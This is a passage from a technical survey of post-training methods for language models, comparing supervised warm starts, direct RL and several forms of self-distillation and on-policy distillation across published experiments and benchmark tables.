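SFT lowered all three scores, and the RL that followed did little to restore them. The model trained with both finished below the original checkpoint on every test. Direct RL gained 4.1 points on MVBench but almost nothing on VideoMME, so the VideoMME gap between direct RL and SFT followed by RL comes almost entirely from the drop caused by SFT.

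Liu, Zhuge and colleagues blame "low-quality" reasoning traces, so we can't tell from this experiment what good ones would have done. The researchers also chose the RL problems using the original checkpoint. They had it attempt each question-answering problem eight times and discarded those it always or never solved, and the remaining problems may have suited the fine-tuned model less well. Written reasoning can't by itself explain the drop, because the direct-RL model in the table also reasoned before answering and lost nothing. Reasoning may still be unhelpful for video, since several RL-trained video models in the same paper scored higher on VideoMME when they answered without reasoning first.

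Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied the choice more thoroughly in *SFT or RL?* and proposed an explanation. R1-Zero had learned under RL to stop in the middle of a solution and recheck its work, which researchers call an "aha moment". They argue that a student model fine-tuned on such solutions learns to write "wait" and "double-check" without doing the checking. They call these "pseudo aha moments" and think they lock the student into rigid imitation that is hard to change with RL afterwards.

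In their main comparison, they applied the same two treatments to a base model and its post-trained version. The SFT stage used 25,000 examples, and the scores are averages over six tests of mathematical and logical reasoning about images.

| Starting checkpoint | Direct RL | SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct (post-trained) | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (base) | 30.7 | 25.7 |

The post-trained model scored 28.8 before any further training, and SFT followed by RL left it nine points lower. It also lost more from the warm start than the base model did, 12.7 points against 5.0, and ended with a lower score than the base model. This is the most direct evidence in this section that imitation harms a post-trained model more than a base model, because no other experiment here compares a base model with its post-trained version while keeping the demonstrations and the RL the same.

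Using less SFT data did not help. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is also post-trained, 5,000 SFT examples lowered the average after RL by 13.5 points compared with direct RL, and 10,000 lowered it by about as much. SFT can still look promising early in RL. The model trained on 10,000 examples began RL with an average reward of about 0.20, against 0.05 for the model without SFT, but finished at about 0.35 against 0.5. Chen, Tu and colleagues gave no reward to responses without a readable answer, and they found that a model could learn the format by trial and error from instructions in the prompt. Part of the early lead may therefore have come from better formatting, which RL would have taught anyway.

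The demonstrations in this study had a serious flaw, though. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, reads only text, so it reasoned from captions that GPT-4o wrote for the images, and GPT-3.5 then removed phrases that revealed this. The student was therefore learning to reproduce reasoning about a caption it did not have. For the smaller datasets, the researchers also picked the examples with the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, on the theory that harder examples teach more. SFT makes its largest corrections on improbable text, so this choice probably made the disruption worse. It wasn't the only cause, because even without this selection, SFT on the full set of 126,000 examples, with no RL afterwards, cut the 3B model's score from 31.8 to 12.7.

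RL also ran for only 49 steps, with four responses per prompt. Direct RL did not always help either. It raised the 3B model's score from 31.8 to 35.4 but had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B (20.3 versus 20.5).

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, found a smaller loss from SFT, using demonstrations that are harder to fault. They cut photographs into pieces, shuffled them, and trained models to say how two of the pieces were originally arranged. With direct RL, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from about chance to almost perfect on two-piece puzzles. They then measured whether the skill carried over to four other visual tests, with the model either reasoning first or answering immediately. For SFT, they used responses chosen by rejection sampling (generating many and keeping the good ones) in the reasoning version, and correct answers alone in the other.

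| Training from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reasoning first (%) | Answering at once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 69.6 |
| SFT | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| Direct RL | 60.9 | 73.2 |
| SFT then RL | 58.9 | 69.9 |

SFT barely changed the average scores but removed most of the gain RL would have produced. Direct RL scored higher on all four tests in both versions, so the pattern is probably not due to a single test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues judged SFT unnecessary for teaching the format because rewards rose quickly without it. However, these scores are for tasks the model did not train on, and SFT could make a skill less general without making the model worse at the tasks it did train on.

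The study also includes direct RL on a base model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Base. The model learned the answer format, but its accuracy on two-piece puzzles then stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. The post-trained Qwen2-VL-2B reached 70.3% when it reasoned first and 98.6% when it answered immediately. The success of direct RL evidently depended on something the model had gained from earlier post-training.

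### Where the warm start made little difference

In two other studies, a post-trained model reached about the same final performance with or without SFT. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a written planning problem, such as scheduling or logistics, into equations and a program that solves them. The model can run code, read the errors and revise its work over up to eight turns. Most of the reward depends on whether the final program finds the known best value. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is already post-trained, in three ways and compared the results on eight benchmarks.

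| Training from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Average by benchmark (%) | Average by problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| Direct RL | 70.4 | 80.4 |
| SFT then RL | 69.6 | 80.3 |

SFT alone delivered most of the gain over the untrained model, which averaged 36.3% by benchmark with the same tools. RL then brought both routes to the same level. The small lead for direct RL in the first column depends on one benchmark, ComplexOR, where the scores of 50% and 38.9% differ by two problems out of 18. Without that benchmark, SFT then RL would be slightly ahead.

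Similar averages also hide large differences on individual benchmarks. On MAMO ComplexLP, a set of harder linear problems, SFT then RL scored 76.6% and direct RL scored 64.0%. But the paper's main model, trained in a separate direct-RL run from the same checkpoint, scored 76.1%. The two direct-RL runs thus differed by 12 points, about as much as the apparent gain from SFT.

When Lu, Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base instead, direct RL could not get the model to follow the output format reliably, and the reward began to fall after about 60 steps. The same method raised the post-trained Qwen3-8B from 23.0% to 67.7%. They conclude that a base model needs a warm start for this task but an instruction-tuned model does not.

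In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained models to grade pairs of responses for how natural they would sound to a native speaker, in 47 language varieties. They used two post-trained models, Qwen3-4B, which reasons before answering, and Llama 4 Scout, which does not. In SFT, the models learned to output grades without reasoning, while the RL prompt asked them to reason first. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, giving each of the five grades equal weight. Preference accuracy is how often a model ranked the two responses as human raters did.

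| Training | Qwen3-4B, F1 | Qwen3-4B, preference (%) | Llama 4 Scout, F1 | Llama 4 Scout, preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 57.1 | 36.1 | 56.3 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 53.7 | 44.2 | 60.1 |
| Direct RL | 39.4 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 62.6 |
| SFT then RL | 39.3 | 58.8 | 45.8 | 61.1 |

The same SFT data made Qwen3-4B worse and Llama 4 Scout much better, probably because SFT trained Qwen3-4B out of a habit it relied on, while Llama 4 Scout had no such habit to lose. Consistent with this, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues noticed that after SFT the models tended to copy the placeholder sentence that marked the place for reasoning in the prompt, instead of reasoning.

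Even so, RL recovered almost all of the loss. The two routes finished level on F1, and direct RL led by 1.2 and 1.5 points on preference accuracy. With 1,766 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the lead is too small to show that direct RL is better. The researchers recommend starting with RL when a task needs reasoning and the available demonstrations contain none, which is a narrower claim than saying SFT should always be skipped.

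### Weak demonstrations and unequal compute

Only one of these six projects, by Chen, Tu and colleagues, focused mainly on the choice between a warm start and direct RL. *VideoAuto-R1* and *PEARL* compare the two in side experiments in an appendix, and DeepSWE covers the comparison in a few sentences. None of the six repeats its training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. PEARL's two direct-RL runs differ by 12 points, which suggests that results on a single benchmark can vary a lot. Most of the SFT runs also date from 2025, when the DeepSpeed bug was in circulation, and none of the projects reports checking its SFT with a second implementation.

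A bigger problem for the case is that many of the demonstrations were poor or incomplete. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues call their own traces poor, and three other projects used demonstrations that lacked something the task depended on. Chen, Tu and colleagues left out the image, PEARL left out tool use and feedback, and MENLO left out the reasoning. That leaves DeepSWE, where SFT came close to the best score before RL began, and *Jigsaw-R1*, where a warm start lowered scores by two to three points on tasks outside training. The large losses all come from vision-language models trained on defective demonstrations. On text tasks, SFT usually made little difference to the model's final performance.

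No project compared the two routes at equal total compute, but this imbalance mostly strengthens the case for direct RL. Except in DeepSWE, where the fine-tuned models had half as many RL steps, the models given SFT first appear to have received the same amount of RL as the others, so they had more training in total and still did not score higher. If SFT leaves the final score unchanged, it wastes compute and the effort of collecting demonstrations.

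The clearest result in favor of SFT first comes from *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to carry out machine-learning projects with software tools. It uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both post-trained judging by their names. Each model gets the same 80 training tasks and 100 RL updates, with and without prior SFT. The SFT demonstrations were recorded on the task itself while an agent worked with extra guidance. With ordinary RL on final outcomes, Qwen3-8B went from 24.8% to 29.6% without SFT and reached 39.2% with it. SFT alone had already reached 38.4%, so almost all of that advantage came from imitation.

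The paper's own RL method, SPICE, also uses a bank of verified solutions to score the model's work. It raised Qwen3-8B to 43.6% without SFT and 52.4% with it, and the larger model to 58.8% and 69.2%. SPICE without a warm start thus beat ordinary RL with one, but the warm start still helped both methods. Both post-trained models gained substantially from demonstrations that fitted the task, although the runs with SFT had more total training and 100 updates may have been too few for direct RL to catch up. *ACLArena* (2026) and *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) also found direct RL weaker on tasks where a model first had to learn how to interact with its tools.

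## The case for training on the model's own outputs

Advocates of on-policy training accept that a post-trained model may need preparation before RL, but they want the training text to come from the model itself. Text sampled from the model covers the situations it gets into, including those that follow from its own mistakes. Advocates also expect this training to disturb fewer of the model's existing behaviors.

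A model's own outputs contain nothing new, so each method of training on them has to add information from outside. A checker can discard failed attempts, a copy of the model can act as the teacher after being given a worked solution, or a stronger model can score the tokens in the outputs.

### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

Rejection fine-tuning is ordinary SFT on those of the model's own responses that pass a check. It is closely related to RL. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of it from GRPO by removing the KL penalty and group normalization, and by rewarding only correct responses below a length limit. The result is SFT on the model's own short, correct answers, without training against the responses that fail.

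In one study, SFT on the model's own outputs shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a released reasoning model, with new samples drawn as training went on. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average response fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. SFT can evidently change a post-trained model's behavior a great deal without lowering its scores, at least when the model generates the training text.

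Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used rejection fine-tuning as a warm start for RL. They began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a post-trained model that solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands. They ran the model itself ten times on each training task and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, so no other model wrote any of the demonstrations. They then ran one pass of SFT on these attempts, excluding from the loss any step that caused a formatting error. SFT raised the score to 20%, and RL then raised it to 39%.

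The warm start also raised the share of test problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts from 31% to 43%. The RL stage sampled ten attempts per problem, so a similar change on the training tasks would have left fewer groups without a learning signal. But Golubev and colleagues did not run RL from the original checkpoint, so we can't tell how much of the 39% depended on the warm start. Together AI's DeepSWE reached a slightly higher final score without a warm start, but its starting model was already better than Qwen2.5 was after SFT.

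Rejection fine-tuning can't teach a task the model never solves, and it may add little where the model already does well. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the post-trained Qwen3-14B on about 16,000 of its own verified mathematics solutions, and its accuracy did not change. RL on the same prompts raised it from 42% to 57%. Rejection fine-tuning probably works best for failures like bad formatting, where the model sometimes gets things right and needs to do so more reliably.

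### Self-distillation

Self-distillation can use demonstrations without training the student to copy them. In the version described by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, one model plays two parts:

1. The student sees only the question and writes a response.
2. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also contains a worked example, with an instruction to answer in its own words.
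3. At each position in the student's response, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights follow as a running average of the student's.

This works only if the example makes the model a better teacher without making it write very differently. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The model chose the right tool call 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with the example. The example contained the answer, so the perfect score is not surprising, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 responses they read. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

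In the most relevant experiment, researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a released reasoning model, on medical questions whose demonstrations gave answers but no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation on the same data instead raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens.

SFT is at a disadvantage when its demonstrations lack reasoning, as they did in MENLO. Shenfeld and colleagues made a better comparison on the tool-use task by also fine-tuning the student on responses written by its example-guided teacher. This worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than self-distillation. Better training text therefore explains part of self-distillation's gain over SFT, and training on the student's own attempts seems to explain the rest.

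Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give a theoretical reason why self-distillation might preserve more of what a model knows than SFT does. They treat reasoning as a path through a graph, with a hint that names only the important steps. In this setup, self-distillation changes probabilities only at those steps, while SFT changes them at every step of the demonstrated path. The proof assumes that pretraining has already taught the routine steps and that related tasks share the important ones.

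In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. The researchers found it hard to use self-distillation to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does. They suggest using it before RL because it raised pass@k for every $k$ up to 128, but they did not run RL afterward.

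Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, tested a related idea with RL. They keep ordinary SFT but change the demonstrations to suit the student. The student writes its own version of an expert's solution with access to the original. A program then repeatedly picks a random point in the text and has the student rewrite what follows. The program keeps or rejects each new version by a rule that favours text the student would be likely to write without the expert's solution.

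SFT on GPT-5's chemistry solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's chemistry accuracy from 34.3% to 61.8% but lowered its average on five older tests from 59.7% to 52.0%. Training on solutions rewritten to suit Qwen gave 66.0% in chemistry and an average of 58.6% on the older tests. Solutions rewritten to suit a different model worked much worse, so the fit to the student matters. On medical questions, one rewrite did about as well as the full procedure, so repeated rewriting isn't always necessary.

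The RL test used Qwen2.5-3B, a base model. It scored 45.7% on hard mathematics problems after GRPO alone and 54.5% after SFT on rewritten solutions followed by GRPO. The advantage is large, but the model trained with SFT had also learned from expert solutions that were not used in the GRPO-only run.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the example-guided copy with a separate and usually stronger teacher. The usual objective is

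$$\mathcal{L}_{OPD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the response, and

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

sums over the vocabulary. This is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each disagreement by the student's probability. Forward KL swaps $p$ and $q$ and so weights it by the teacher's. Suppose the teacher divides its probability evenly between two continuations and the student puts 99% on one of them. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61, because forward KL penalizes the student much more for neglecting an option the teacher likes.

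Computing the full sum takes a lot of memory, so many developers use only the token the student actually wrote. Its advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely, without specifying a replacement.

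Unlike GRPO, this method provides a training signal even when every response in a group fails. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a lower bound on the student's success rate at the start of RL. If the teacher succeeds with probability $p_T$ and the KL divergence summed over a whole response is at most $\varepsilon$, the student succeeds with probability at least $p_T-\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. With a teacher at 80% and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the student must reach at least 70%. The guarantee weakens quickly as responses get longer. A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, which lowers the bound to 9% for the same teacher.

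### Starting RL from a distilled model

*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct RL with RL after each of two kinds of preparation, using Qwen3-8B and its vision-language counterpart Qwen3-VL-8B. Judging by their names, both models were already post-trained. Larger models from the same families were the teachers. All three routes used the same RL settings, and the scores are averages over eight text benchmarks and twenty vision-language benchmarks.

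| Student | Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | On-policy distillation | 60.7 | 63.0 |

On text, distillation raised the score before RL by only half a point, but after RL the distilled model was more than seven points ahead of the model trained with RL directly. SFT gave the highest score before RL but the lowest after it. Pass@k would not have predicted distillation's advantage either, since with 64 attempts the original model solved 80.4% of the prompts and the distilled model solved 80.0%.

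Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation improves the student's choices while leaving alternatives for RL to explore. Entropy at words typical of reasoning was 1.05 after distillation, 0.97 without preparation and 0.24 after SFT. The routes did not use equal total compute, because the distilled student received an extra stage of training from a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

SFT on expert trajectories also failed to help in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026). The student was Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which, judging by its name, was also post-trained. After 300 steps of GRPO, the SFT warm start had raised the reward on the training tasks, but the model did no better on held-out tasks than with direct RL.

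Acikgoz and colleagues compared distillation and SFT more closely, although they started from a base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method, using the same teacher, Qwen3-14B, and the same mathematics prompts, and then ran 260 steps of GRPO. They tried several stopping points for each method. Accuracy before RL was similar, with SFT slightly ahead on average. After RL, the distilled models scored between 38.5% and 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and the SFT models scored between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT runs had stalled by step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving at the end.

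The two sets of checkpoints had overlapping policy entropy, and some SFT models started with higher entropy but finished lower, so the narrowing Dong and colleagues observed after SFT can't be the whole explanation. Distilled models also finished with better results in repeats with two smaller base models, but in those repeats they were already more accurate before RL.

Two details make the result less decisive. For the SFT stage before RL, Acikgoz and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate they used for SFT elsewhere in the paper, and Limozin and colleagues had shown that too low a rate can weaken an SFT baseline. The matched starting accuracy reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Acikgoz and colleagues also report that GRPO alone, on a different set of problems, took the same base model to 38.5%. That equals the weakest distilled run and beats every SFT run, so some of the apparent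 benefit of distillation may come from avoiding a poor SFT stage.

Qiao and colleagues extended the comparison to agents, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B, post-trained judging by its name, as the student. Each route had 100 training steps, and for the prepared models the first 40 were the warm start. The table shows success on unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and scores in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments.

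| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation only | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| GRPO only | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| Better of two SFT warm starts, then GRPO | 87.8 | 63.6 |
| On-policy distillation, then GRPO | 96.7 | 68.2 |

Distillation alone did badly, so its value here was in helping RL. In these runs, the student learned only the teacher's top choice at each point in the student's own attempts, which is a simpler target than the reverse KL in the theory. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since another run that used GRPO for both stages scored 76.5% on ALFWorld, ten points below the GRPO run in the table.

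### Students that are already strong

The least encouraging results for on-policy distillation come from strong students. Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL until it reached 38.5% accuracy, within 3.6 points of Qwen3-14B. When they then distilled it using Qwen3-14B as the teacher, its accuracy fell to 28.4%. The same base model without prior RL reached 29.2% after an equal amount of distillation, so distillation appears to have erased the entire gain from RL.

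The training objective did not reveal the problem, because the student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking while its accuracy fell. RL had trained the student to solve problems in ways to which the teacher assigned lower probability, and distillation removed them. Advocates of direct RL fear that SFT will cause the same loss of problem-solving methods, but here it happened even though the student was trained on its own outputs.

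Acikgoz and colleagues also distilled base models and their post-trained versions. The final column gives the range across three teachers of different sizes.

| Student | Version | Before (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | 1.3 | 19.9–20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 18.1 | 20.6–20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 18.6 | 25.3–26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruct | 25.1 | 24.4–25.6 |
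| Qwen3-1.7B | Base | 10.8 | 20.3–23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Post-trained | 29.5 | 29.2–31.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 18.9 | 29.2–32.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Post-trained | 39.6 | 37.7–39.3 |

The smallest base model gained about 19 points and its instruct version about 2.5, but both finished near 20%. Distillation mostly gave the base model what the instruct version already had from instruction tuning. The post-trained Qwen3-4B ended below its starting score with every teacher. It had little to learn from them because they scored only 40% to 43% and the Qwen Team had already used on-policy distillation to make it.

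These results don't show whether distillation prepares a post-trained model for RL, because Acikgoz and colleagues did not run RL on the post-trained students afterwards. Dong and colleagues' Qwen3-8B also gained almost nothing from distillation, but it did much better in the RL that followed. The danger is greatest when RL has already brought the student close to the teacher's level.

Using a stronger teacher and stopping distillation earlier both help. When Acikgoz and colleagues first used RL to raise the 14-billion-parameter teacher from 42% to 57%, a new base student reached 42.2%, compared with 29.2% using the teacher before RL. Choosing a larger teacher did not help, and Qwen3-8B was a better teacher for the 4-billion-parameter base model than Qwen3-32B. Across nine runs with the 4-billion-parameter student, accuracy averaged 33.1% after 40 steps of distillation and 30.4% after 200.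 RL also worked best from the checkpoint where accuracy had peaked.

### What on-policy data does by itself

Most comparisons between on-policy training and SFT change several things at once, including the objective and often the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied who wrote the training text (the student or the teacher), the loss (forward or reverse KL) and the learning rate (low or five times higher). In every case, the student learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities.

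The main student was Llama-3.2-1B, a base model judging by its name. The teachers were 8-billion-parameter Llama models that the researchers had trained for medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The researchers ran each combination three times and measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks.

Piskorz and colleagues found no evidence that training on a model's own samples protects its earlier abilities. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. At the low learning rate, scores on the unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. At the high rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points with either kind of text.

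One of the main arguments for on-policy training is that it causes less forgetting, but the way Shenfeld and colleagues tuned their baselines weakens it. They reported much less forgetting with self-distillation than with SFT, but they chose each baseline's settings by its accuracy on the new task. That could have favoured a learning rate high enough to damage older skills when a lower one would have taught the task nearly as well. Piskorz and colleagues found such a case with forward KL, where lowering the rate removed most of the forgetting and hardly changed accuracy on the new task.

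On-policy text gave 10 to 15 points higher accuracy on a harder version of the arithmetic task, under both kinds of KL. It also mattered much more for reverse KL, whose updates nearly vanish for tokens the student gives a low probability, even when the teacher gives them a high one. But the advantage on harder problems did not reliably last through RL. After 300 steps, the best models included some trained on teacher-written text that had started near 0%. Models distilled with reverse KL at the low rate improved quickly and then collapsed.

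The experiment used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and teacher responses that mostly averaged 94 to 135 tokens. Mistakes can compound more in longer solutions. In a single set of runs on mathematics problems with responses of about 620 tokens, on-policy text with reverse KL scored highest. Dong and colleagues also varied the source of the training text and the type of KL separately, using Qwen3-VL-8B. After RL, student-generated text led by 1.1 points with reverse KL and 5.7 with forward KL. The case for on-policy preparation is therefore stronger for larger models and longer tasks, but its supposed protection against forgetting may come largely from a low learning rate.

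Piskorz and colleagues' off-policy method also differs from ordinary SFT because it uses the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens. Their results suggest that a developer could get much of the benefit without generating new text throughout training, by storing these probabilities with a fixed set of teacher responses.

### Merging specialists in current pipelines

Developers of large open models now use on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills. According to Lambert, the emerging recipe is to train specialist models in parallel and then distil them into one student. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the student was a general SFT model with seven specialist teachers, six of them trained with GRPO. The student answered each prompt, and the specialist for that subject scored its tokens. The developers switched off the task rewards, so at this stage the student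 learned only from the teachers' probabilities.

Solar Open 2 combined twelve specialist teachers with about 250 billion parameters each. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers didn't use SFT on the teachers' responses because the student would get no guidance on the situations its own errors lead to. Only one teacher fitted on the accelerators at a time, so the developers kept the others in ordinary memory and swapped them in as needed. DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and MiMo-V2-Flash could mix the teachers' scores with ordinary task rewards.

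Some developers average the specialists' weights before distillation to give the student a better start. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does this with five specialists made from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a post-trained model. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student merged from six specialists before distillation recovered 97.0% of their average improvement, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The distillation focused on problems that the specialists could solve and the student could not.

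These pipelines mostly use distillation after RL, to transfer what the specialists have learned, so they provide little evidence about distillation as a warm start. They do avoid the conditions in which Acikgoz and colleagues' student lost ten points. Each specialist is well ahead of the student in its own subject, and specialists that branched from the student's checkpoint probably still reason much as the student does.

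## Whether the model can already earn reward

Advocates of a warm start and advocates of direct RL disagree partly about something a developer can measure: how often the checkpoint already does what RL is meant to reinforce. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail and each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $G$ attempts in a group then fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. GRPO learns nothing in either case, so the chance of a learning signal is whatever remains:

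$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

When $p$ is very small, the chance that a group is useful is about $Gp$. Doubling the group size then nearly doubles the share of useful groups, but it also doubles the number of responses in each group. At a success rate of 0.001, the model has to generate about 1,000 responses for every useful group.

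The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. A strong checkpoint may waste more groups on easy problems than on impossible ones, in which case it needs harder problems rather than demonstrations. The formula also applies to each problem separately. A model with an average success rate of 10% gets a signal from 57% of its groups if every problem is equally hard, but from none if it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest.

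A low success rate can have several causes. The model may be able to do the task but write its answer in a format the scoring program can't read. It may be able to carry out each step but lack the strategy for combining them as the task requires. Or it may lack knowledge that the answer depends on, such as a fact or a derivation. SFT can teach the format, the strategy and the knowledge, but a post-trained model can often pick up a format without SFT.

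### Learning a new format

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, a search agent with an unusual format. At each step, the model writes a small block of structured text that runs a search, records facts from the results or gives the answer. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and explained the format in the prompt with an example. Without further training, the model already answered 34.9% of the test questions correctly. The researchers used groups of six answers, so at that success rate about 92% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers if the questions were equally hard.

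They also tried a warm start on 600 of the model's own runs, keeping only those with correct answers and valid formatting. The scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Training from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9 |
| SFT | 32.3 |
| Direct RL | 51.2 |
| SFT then RL | 49.5 |

The warm start made training steadier. Direct RL sometimes collapsed partway through, and the model then wrote garbled actions that the program couldn't run. This never happened after SFT. But the warm start did not raise the final score, which was 1.7 points lower than with direct RL. That difference is small enough to be chance variation between training runs, and the researchers call the two results comparable.

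In FactAgent's direct RL, the researchers also rewarded individual steps that recorded useful facts, which ordinary GRPO does not do. With a reward for the final answer alone, the score reached only 40.5%. Still, the result agrees with PEARL, where post-trained models learned the output format under direct RL and a base model did not.

A prompt can't supply every format. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and then continues with only the question and the summary in view. It marks the summaries with new special tokens added to the vocabulary. A model is very unlikely to produce a token it has never trained on in the right place by chance, so direct RL would have almost nothing to reinforce.

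The researchers therefore began with SFT. They cut existing worked solutions into segments of up to about 6,000 tokens and had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 write the summaries. One of their two starting checkpoints, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was already post-trained. After SFT it scored 29.5% on AIME 2024, and RL raised that to 50.9%. In a parallel run with ordinary, uninterrupted reasoning, RL raised the score from 26.7% to 38.8%. The other checkpoint, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base, gained less from the new format, finishing at 52.3% compared with 50.3% for ordinary reasoning.

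In a further test, Yan, Jiang and colleagues separated what SFT had taught from what RL had taught. They replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and let the model continue from them.

| Test | Effect of outside summaries after SFT | Effect after SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +2.9 | −2.5 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.8 | −2.2 |
| AMC 2023 | +2.1 | −1.2 |

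SFT taught the model to write summaries in the right form, but it learned what to put in them from RL. After SFT alone, it would have done better with someone else's summaries, whereas its own were more useful to it after RL. The changes are small, but the results on all three tests moved in the same direction each time.

### Reward without the wanted behavior

GRPO can reinforce the wrong behavior even when a group contains both successes and failures. On average, it makes a behavior more likely only if responses that include it score above the group's mean. Suppose a model uses a tool in 10% of its responses and succeeds in half of those, while it succeeds in 70% of the others. The overall success rate is 68%, and about 95% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. But responses that use the tool do worse than average, so training discourages the tool before the model gets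 the practice that might have raised its success rate with the tool to 90%.

Something like this seems to have happened in *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a post-trained reasoning model that scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 without tools. They wanted it to run Python code repeatedly, up to 50 times per problem. In direct RL, the model drifted towards using the tool as little as possible. The researchers then rewarded correct answers only if the model had used the tool. Tool use rose at first, but the model often went back to reasoning at length in text and running a shallow check. They call this "interaction collapse".

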